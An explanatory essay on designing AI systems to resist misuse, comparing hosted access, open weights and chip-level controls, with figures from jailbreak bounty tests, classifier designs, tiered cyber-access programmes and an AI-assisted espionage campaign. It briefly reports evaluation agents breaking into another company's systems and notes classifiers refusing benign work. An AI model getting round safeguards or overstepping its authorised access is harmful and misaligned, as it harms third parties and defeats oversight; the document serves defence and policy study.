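# Building AI Systems That Resist Misuse: Design Limits and Retained Oversight by Designers or Law Enforcement

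## What it would mean for an AI system to resist misuse

An AI system resists misuse to the extent that it is difficult, risky or expensive to use for harmful aims. Designers can pursue this through built-in restrictions or retained oversight. A built-in restriction is a limit that designers place in the system before delivery and that works without any later contact with them. Retained oversight is a power over the system that someone keeps after the handover. The operator is the person or organisation that runs or directs the system, and is unsafe if it has harmful aims or takes too little care. An overseer is any party other than the operator that can observe, limit, report or stop the system once it is in use, such as its designer, a regulator or the police.

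Design limits and retained oversight are both familiar from older technology. Commercial drones are limited by preset virtual boundaries, and a drone that reaches one gives a warning and hovers in place (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*). Banks retain oversight of the cards they issue and can freeze a customer's card.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) gave an early and influential statement of the question for AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They asked whether makers of AI chips could add features that prevent copying, restrict access or support audits. They also asked about "central access licensing", in which customers use a capability on remote servers and never receive the underlying code. The provider could then cap the speed of use and prohibit harmful uses in its terms.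 The paper settled neither question. Secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones, and Brundage and colleagues knew of none developed for AI. They also left open how well a provider of central access could distinguish malicious uses from others. Some workshop participants thought the concentration of AI services in a few organisations was a bigger threat than anything else on the agenda.

### Who holds the weights

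A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a weight is the strength of one connection between these units. Training adjusts these numerical weights until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further for their own purposes.

Under hosted access, users send requests and receive answers over a network, while the model's weights stay on servers that the provider controls. Schemes that use this arrangement to set who may use what are called structured access. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Intermediate options exist, such as release to approved applicants, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the important dividing line at the point where the weights become public.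 Once that happens, the developer can no longer update filters, monitor patterns of use, revoke access or shut the system down for the copies in circulation.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the spread of risk from released weights is irreversible and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same points but adds that open-weight models have real research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, a capability that people can use only under supervision today will probably be downloadable fairly soon.

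### Four powers and three places

"Oversight" covers several distinct powers. An overseer may be able to see what the operator does with the system, refuse a particular request, report what it knows to somebody else, or stop the operator's use altogether. A referral is a report in which a provider passes information about a user to the police.

These powers can sit on the provider's server, in the chip that runs the model, or in the model's weights. The table shows roughly which of them still work in each place, assuming the operator physically possesses the chip (third column) or the weights (fourth column).

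| Power | Provider's server | Chip | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | Yes, every request and answer | In part: that the chip is running, perhaps how much, but not what it writes | No, apart from traces in the output |
| Refuse | Yes, under rules the provider can change later | In part: the chip can refuse to run, but cannot judge a single request | Yes, until the operator removes the restriction |
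| Report | Yes | In part: only what the chip records, and only if it has a connection | No |
| Stop | Yes, by closing the account | Yes, if the chip needs a licence that can lapse | No |

The chip column describes a design, not a typical chip on sale. The "traces" in the last column are marks such as fingerprints. For example, Anderljung and Hazell mention a technique that gives each copy of an image generator its own invisible mark, so that an investigator can link a picture to the user who received that copy. The mark helps only once the picture is in circulation.

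Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, gives an example of a restriction built into the system being delivered. Suppose researchers want to publish a program that describes photographs in words, but don't want it to help anyone track individuals. They could train it only on pictures without people, but it might generalise well enough to describe people anyway. A better plan is to train a second, simpler program to classify pictures as acceptable or not, and have the first describe only the acceptable ones. This protection works only if nobody can separate the two programs. Cryptographers have a theory of how to scramble a program so that it still works but is hard to take apart. *TASRA* proposes using it here, but acknowledges that the known methods were too inefficient to be practical.

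### One fraudster, three systems

In spear phishing, an attacker sends personal emails that each appear to come from a colleague or friend of the recipient, in order to extract passwords or money. This used to take a lot of research and writing for every victim. In 2023, according to Anderljung and Hazell, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words of output from one of its models. At that rate, 10,000 emails of 150 words would have cost about four dollars, so the price of the text is no obstacle to an attacker who wants to send thousands.

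Suppose first that a scammer uses a hosted model. When he opens an account, the provider can check his identity and compare it with lists of known scammers. When he asks for an email, the provider's software can examine the request. But a single fraudulent email may look much like a marketing letter, and a provider that refused all such letters would lose many honest customers. A pattern may appear after a few hundred requests. The provider can then refuse more of them, close the account or refer the case to the police, who may get a warrant for the logs. The scammer can try another provider, but he leaves records behind.

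Now he downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer. The developer knows at most that someone downloaded the file. If the model has been trained to refuse this kind of work, its refusals slow him down for as long as they last. No outsider sees what he types. The first party that might notice is the email service that carries the messages, then perhaps a suspicious recipient, then a bank. They can block a message or a payment, but they can't control the model. The police can seize his computer if they find him, but others can still download the same file.

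For the third case, suppose the model runs only on a chip whose licence the maker renews every month. The maker may know who bought the chip, and it learns at each renewal that the chip is still in use. But it doesn't know what the model is writing, and an email fraud may need no more computing than an ordinary firm's correspondence, so the maker probably won't notice the fraud. If a bank's complaint leads the police to the fraudster, the maker can stop the model by declining the next renewal. With the hosted model, one company could both notice the misuse and stop it. Here, someone with the authority to share the bank's information has to pass it to the chip maker.

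The licence also does nothing about models that run on ordinary machines. Anderljung and Hazell recount how two researchers in 2021 used a drug-discovery system on a 2015 laptop to generate a list of more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours.

### Harder for whom

These arrangements change how much time, money and skill the fraudster needs and his risk of arrest, but none makes the fraud impossible. "Harder" can reasonably mean no more than that. Current safeguards also make misuse harder without preventing it. In late 2025, the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that safeguards had improved, but that sophisticated attackers still got past them about half the time when they had ten attempts.

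An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the ten attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and a provider that closed the account after three would cut the attacker's chance from a half to a little under a fifth. This estimate is rough because real attackers learn from failure and can open new accounts. Still, an imperfect safeguard is more useful when somebody monitors the failed attempts, which nobody does on a downloaded model.

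How well a deterrent works depends on who faces it. The mildest case is the careless customer, such as a firm that lets an AI system send payments without anyone checking them. Strictly, this is not misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell define as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". Brundage and colleagues also exclude unintentional harm. Designers still have good reason to consider careless customers, because built-in restrictions ought to work best on people who aren't trying to get round them.

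A lone criminal does have that wish, but has limited means. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorts attackers who might steal a model's weights into five tiers. Zhang summarises the second as one person with good security skills, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. An organised group can divide the work. Zhang puts groups with defined roles at about 12 to 30 people and those with a formal hierarchy at 30 to 100, and notes that the larger ones can recover from failures that would stop an individual. So a group may need very little effort per member to overcome a restriction on downloaded weights, because one member with the right skills can remove it for everyone.

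States pose a different problem. RAND's top tier is an operation comparable to 1,000 leading experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A state may also have legal power over the provider or the chip maker, so the company overseeing the system would answer to the state operating it. *TASRA* suggests that the techniques that hinder criminals could also hinder states without strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, it suggests other measures, such as tools for mediation and agreements to share control of powerful systems.

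In 2018, Brundage and colleagues thought that limits on the spread of AI code were unlikely to succeed fully on their own, partly because not everyone would comply and partly because determined and well-funded actors could resort to espionage. They thought a combination of measures could probably reduce the risk from less capable actors. Developers have been slow to specify which actors their safeguards are meant to stop. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in April 2026. Magic, a small developer, gave the example of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described nobody. A developer's claim that a model resists misuse is very hard to test unless the developer specifies whom it is guarding against and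 how much time and money they have.

### The misuse chain

Many of the fraudster's obstacles had nothing to do with the AI system. Anderljung and Hazell, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), keep track of such factors with a three-stage model they call the misuse chain. First, a person acquires the capabilities needed to do harm, including some unrelated to AI, such as email accounts or chemicals. Second, the misuse takes place and harm spreads by some route. Third, the consequences follow: punishment for the culprit, compensation for the victim, and new rules. Interventions can modify the capabilities, mitigate the harm or respond to it.

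The powers to refuse and to stop belong mostly to the first stage. Seeing and reporting are often useful later, because a provider's log or a mark in the output helps a platform remove a fake picture and the police find its maker. Anderljung and Hazell give an example of the last stage working on its own. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until he told them what he had done. Partly in response, the US government's portal for public comments now uses tests to screen out automated submissions.

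Measures early in the chain tend to be blunt. A model that will not write about violence is no use to a novelist, as Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, more or less observe. Their longer paper turns this into a calculation, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios:

- Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
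- Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of honest uses caught) × (effect on a misuse ÷ effect on an honest use)

Multiplying the Value Ratio by the Targetedness Ratio gives the harm prevented for each unit of honest value lost. In an invented example, there is one misuse for every thousand honest uses, and a misuse does a hundred times as much harm as an honest use does good, so the Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of honest uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 30. The product is 3, so the filter is worth having. If it blocked 30% of honest uses instead, the product would fall to 0.3, and the filter would do more harm than it prevents. Nobody knows the real inputs precisely, especially the number of misuses, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

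Anderljung and Hazell prefer to intervene late in the chain of misuse where possible, when more of the facts are known. They make exceptions when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is very large, or a restriction would barely affect honest users. Email fraud is a doubtful candidate for limits on what a model may write, because the text looks so much like legitimate business email, so they put more weight on logging suspicious requests and improving recipients' defences. For models that can predict toxins, they favour hosted access with filters and logs, but add that controls on the companies that synthesise the chemicals probably matter even more.

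## The case for keeping the system on the designer's servers

A developer that releases a model as a file gives users everything they need to alter it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues instead for structured access, in which people use the model through an interface whose rules the developer can enforce and never get enough information to build a modified copy. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order work in a similar way. They screen orders for dangerous sequences and send customers the DNA but not the machine that made it.

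In Shevlane's view, publishing the file with some part held back is a poor substitute for keeping the system on the designer's servers. A hospital can disclose one fact from a patient's record and keep the rest private, but know-how is harder to separate, because anyone who knows enough to use a tool for good ends usually knows enough to use it for bad ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they considered often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, which made it unusable except to people who found a substitute online, and those people could use it without restriction.

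A developer that keeps the weights can control use through procedures as well as software. Suppose it doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients. It could strip medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model less useful to medical students. Or it could leave the model unchanged, ask customers what they want it for, and turn away those who plan to diagnose. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. It allowed uses it considered safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and decided case by case whether to allow uses such as writing social media posts. Since every request passed through its servers, it could check whether customers kept to the rules, block those who didn't, and revise the rules as it learned more. Customers can also adapt a hosted model to their needs, if the developer vets the changes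 and makes them on its own machines.

Shevlane admits that hosting doesn't suit every case. A self-driving car can't depend on a constant internet connection, and many university laboratories can't afford to run a service. For the laboratories, he suggests a shared organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access.

### The layers between a user and an answer

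A provider can check for misuse at every stage, from the opening of an account to after an answer is delivered. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, Clifford describes most of the checks now in use and says that none is wholly reliable. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and within 24 hours of the release users found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Providers therefore combine checks so that one may catch what another misses. But the checks don't fail independently, and a well-disguised request may get past several at once.

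The provider first checks who is asking, which lets it turn away people it has already banned but reveals little about what an accepted customer will do. These checks also depend on the provider's ability to spot false identities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch announcement for a model released in September 2026, describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities. An attacker can also take over an approved customer's account. This may be partly why OpenAI told individual members of its cybersecurity programme to use hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in, from September 2026 (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

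An input classifier is a smaller program, often a language model itself, that scores each request before the main model answers. It can stop an openly dangerous question with little computation. It does badly when the danger appears only in the answer, or when a harmless-looking question is one step in a longer plan.

Developers also train the main model to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model at the time, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one request in twelve still got through. A model also cannot check what people tell it about themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.

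Output classifiers check a model's reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. They are useful when an innocent-looking question produces a dangerous reply. Early versions examined only the reply, so they could miss a dangerous reply whose meaning depended on the question.

After a conversation, the provider can search its records for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. This review can cover weeks of activity, but it starts after the model has already given some help. For example, in November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, labelled GTG-1002, that used its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating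 its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. By then the group had broken into a small number of its targets.

The checks on accounts, requests and answers all failed to prevent the campaign, and review caught it late. But if the group had used a downloaded model, the victims would have had to discover the intrusions themselves. We can't tell from this case how many similar campaigns go unnoticed, because Anthropic can report only those it finds.

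Suspension, the last layer, closes an account but doesn't stop its owner from opening another, so it depends on the identity checks. Clifford also mentions milder steps, such as a warning or a temporary reduction in access. OpenAI has added another by training Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests with both harmful and harmless uses when a user is flagged as potentially high-risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). This lets the provider act on a suspicion too weak to justify a ban. The provider can also refer a serious case to the police.

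### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of one part of this stack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written statement of what the model may and may not discuss. On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's public chat service, the two classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which is a large increase for a safeguard most customers never need.

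A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested an updated version of that design and three successors. Anthropic offered testers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each reply against a list of points that a harmful answer would contain. A reply counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of these points as an unguarded model's answer did. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

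| Design | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that checks the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
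| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Most of the saving in the last row comes from the probe. While a model writes, it computes lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate how likely the exchange is to be harmful. It adds almost no computation because the model already produces the numbers. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. If the first design in the table cost about as much as the 2025 version, the newest one adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

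The newest design refused one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals is lower. But that rate is an average across all users, and a chemist may be refused often while someone planning a holiday almost never will be. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe used alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

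The evidence on security is encouraging but more limited than the table may suggest. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest design and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found a strategy that answered all eight questions in the required detail. At the first design's failure rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities. If queries were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The newest design is probably harder to beat, but one discovery is too little to tell by how much. The rounds also differed in their rewards, questions and the models protected.

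Paid testers aren't the most capable attackers either. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Evading the classifiers often also makes the model's answers worse. In one check, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect such losses to last, since attackers can probably find methods that harm the answers less.

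All these tests concern weapons of mass destruction, where few honest people need the most dangerous details. Classifying requests is harder in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask for much the same things.

### One model, several levels of access

An engineer who wants to repair a bank's software and a thief who wants to rob the bank both need to find the software's flaws. A single rule for everyone will either help the thief or obstruct the engineer. Tiered access gives different customers different rules. Shevlane had already proposed it, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI adopted it for their strongest models.

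Anthropic first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that protect important software, through Project Glasswing. It acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse that wider release would need. In June 2026 it nevertheless released a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Classifiers pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A user whose harmless question triggers a classifier may therefore get a less capable answer, where a plain filter would have given none. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure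 providers.

Their September 2026 successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights. The two remain separate only as long as customers have no copy of those weights.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also loosened some of its earlier restrictions. Anyone may now use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but requests to write exploits still go to a weaker model. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session for people using its coding tool. It also reported that its biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than they had at Fable 5's launch. These figures are relative, so they don't show what share of honest requests the company still blocks. The system card says the classifiers will continue to stop some benign work "out of an abundance of caution", and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

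Security teams can apply for fewer restrictions through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and researchers in biology and medicine can apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. By late November 2026, both programmes gave access to a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic vets the applicants, but the US government also influences access. The government helped develop the life sciences programme. According to the notices collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time after its launch. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved and export controls were lifted.

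OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a security programme with two tiers. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for organisations that do advanced work such as authorised attacks on their own systems. In a test from August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out advanced cybersecurity requests, such as turning several flaws into a working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained version available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

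Blue makes so little difference here because it removes the classifiers around the model but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. The model refused 98% of requests in this test, but only 59% in the jailbreak tests that OpenAI later used to compare it with Astra. The two sets of requests differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model's own refusals work much better against people who ask openly than against people who try to get round them.

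OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September, it planned to open Astra's advanced security functions first to a small group of testers and then to Blue members. It has since tightened the rules. Under those in force in late November 2026, Blue members get the relaxed version of Astra only inside an organisation approved for Red, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red itself. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, but only businesses can apply for Red. OpenAI decides each case by weighing the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

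This gives two companies considerable influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the programmes as a new centre of power in the industry. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their vulnerabilities.

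Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands. He argues that governments could set the conditions of access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters hope, because it lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and because many tools, such as workplace surveillance, mainly help those who already have authority. These are good reasons to think that hosted access could be made accountable to the public, but the published criteria for Astra leave the decision with OpenAI.

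### Gaps in the provider's view

Hosted access depends on keeping the weights from thieves as well as from customers. Developers respond with stronger security. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI began encrypting saved copies and isolating its internal systems more strictly. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The resulting copy may have no safeguards. Providers can limit the number of requests per customer to hinder this process, called distillation, but a rival can weaken the limit by using thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic closed one well-known route to distillation, at first only for new accounts to avoid disrupting existing customers.

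A provider also knows less about its users when they reach its model through another firm. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Fable 5.1 on their cloud platforms, and other firms build products on models like it. The provider may then know which firm is paying but not who is using the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell their access, build it into products or pass it on to customers. It could hardly impose the same ban on ordinary access without losing much of its business, so there it has to rely more on classifiers, which can examine a request even when the sender is unknown.

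Some business customers insist that the provider keep no record of what they ask. OpenAI's zero data retention keeps the content of their requests out of the logs used to detect abuse. Automatic checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that these checks evaluated each interaction individually, while some serious risks show up only across several. An investigation like the one into GTG-1002 would be much harder without records.

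The two companies first answered this differently. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. A company risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) called this essential for detecting attacks spread over multiple requests. It also predicted that customers would dislike the rule and that it could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to detect risks across interactions while keeping the promise of zero retention. Within weeks, Anthropic had announced a comparable system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer and monitors them there automatically. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable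 5.1 with no retention.

Competition evidently limits how much oversight a provider can insist on. Anthropic's new arrangement should work well for an honest bank worried about a rogue employee. It looks weaker when the customer is the unsafe operator, because by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse, which would depend on the automatic monitoring.

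The provider can also be a careless operator. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards for its customers but had not applied them to its own use of the models.

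A user who divides a task between several providers is harder to stop, because each company may see only a few ordinary questions and no company's records contain the whole plan. OpenAI is working with others in the industry on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which could help them compare attacks but wouldn't let one company see what a customer asked another. Defenders of hosted access can reply that dividing a task takes skill, and that the hardest part may still need a leading model, whose provider can examine that part. This reply is weaker if the hardest part looks innocent on its own. It will also weaken as downloadable models improve, because users can then do the incriminating parts on their own computers.

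## The case for building control into AI chips

Someone who downloads a model escapes the provider's oversight but still needs chips to run it, and the largest systems need thousands of specialised chips. Some researchers therefore propose overseeing the use of these chips through hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it) that let an outside party verify or limit how the operator uses the chip.

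In some ways, chips are a better place to build in controls than model weights. A file of weights is easy to copy, and nobody can count the copies. Each chip is a physical object with its own identity, and very few companies can run the factories needed to make more. Advanced AI also depends on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this dependence first among its technical arguments for control through computing power, and expects it to grow. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that the supply chain for the most advanced chips lies within a few allied countries. If their governments agreed on a control, every new leading chip could have it.

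The United States already restricts exports of these chips to China, but its rules work mainly before a sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell what happens to the chips afterwards. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a long supply chain and said the trouble lay with "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia had stopped selling to one firm, Megaspeed of Singapore, after meeting obstruction when it tried to inspect some shipments.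 Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Whatever the truth of that case, inspections require travel and the customer's cooperation, whereas a mechanism built into a chip stays with it wherever it is taken.

Two reports from early 2024 described ways to put this idea into practice. CNAS called for a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was genuine and up to date and, where the rules required it, the chip had a current operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed licences too. It also described a "fixed set" design that would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips, so that buyers couldn't join thousands of them into one supercomputer.

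Much of the technology is already in use. As CNAS points out, iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many online games use a security chip to catch cheats. The leading chip firms already sell products with many of the features that a governance scheme would need, but they didn't design those features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that the leading firms could close this gap with 18 months to four years of work.

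### What a chip can prove about itself

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device that proves to a distant party which device it is and what software it runs. It depends on a pair of keys, two long numbers that belong together. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but can't feasibly work out the private key from it. In a typical scheme:

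1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The chip measures its firmware by computing a short fingerprint of it. Changing even one character of the firmware would change the fingerprint.
3. A verifier elsewhere sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs this number together with its measurements. Because the number is new each time, an old report won't do.
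4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values for approved firmware.

Nvidia has offered a service of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of its data-centre chips since May 2026. Customers install a small program on their own machines. According to Nvidia, the program collects measurements from each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI runs), and the chip signs them with certificates stored on it. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. The program can read the machine's state but can't change it, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects.

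Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the previous generation, Hopper, but can't attest to it. This excludes many of the chips that smugglers have moved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, that traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. The chips were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, all of which predate Blackwell.

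Passing an attestation check shows only that a genuine chip is running unaltered firmware, not which model the operator has loaded or who is typing the requests. CNAS wants to extend attestation with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. With these, a company could prove how much computing a training run took, or which dataset it used, without handing over the data. Chips with such environments are on sale, but the governance scheme, in which a regulator asks for a particular proof and the chip supplies it, exists mainly in proposals.

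### Finding a chip by signal delay

The time a chip takes to return a signed report limits how far away it can be, though the report alone doesn't reveal its location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply t milliseconds later, the signal has made a round trip, so the chip can be at most about 150t km away. Light travels through optical fibre at roughly two thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 100t km. The lower limit holds only if the whole route is fibre, because radio signals travel faster.

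Suppose a cloud company registers its chips at a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the verifier has a server in nearby Singapore. If a chip's reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip must be within 750 km of Singapore, or within 500 km if the signal went by fibre. It cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 by fibre. It could still be in Sumatra or Kuala Lumpur. To rule those out, the verifier would need servers in other places, each with its own circle of possible locations, and would look for the area where all the circles overlap.

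A slow reply is much less informative. If it took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 km, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip might have gone abroad, or the network might just be congested. If the chip takes 4 milliseconds to sign its reply and the verifier can't be sure of that figure, the radius grows by another 600 km. A verifier therefore needs servers close to the honest operators, and should treat a late reply as a reason to test again or send an inspector. It also needs the signature, because without it the reply could have come from a different machine.

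*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that chips able to report their location accurately would make compliance easier for honest owners, because they could show that nobody had diverted their chips to a restricted buyer.

Nvidia's version of this gives a weaker guarantee than the geometry allows. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* quoted an Nvidia official as saying that the software used the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location about as well as other internet services can. That may be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it doesn't prove that the chip lies inside a given circle. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register, says the chip's certificate signs the delay along with readings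 such as temperature and power use. Nvidia and American inspectors can then compare the result with the data centre named on the export licence.

At first the software was optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, the day before Huang's first session with congressional investigators, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to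 ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the wider overhaul was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act, still before it in December 2026, would require security mechanisms in exported chips.

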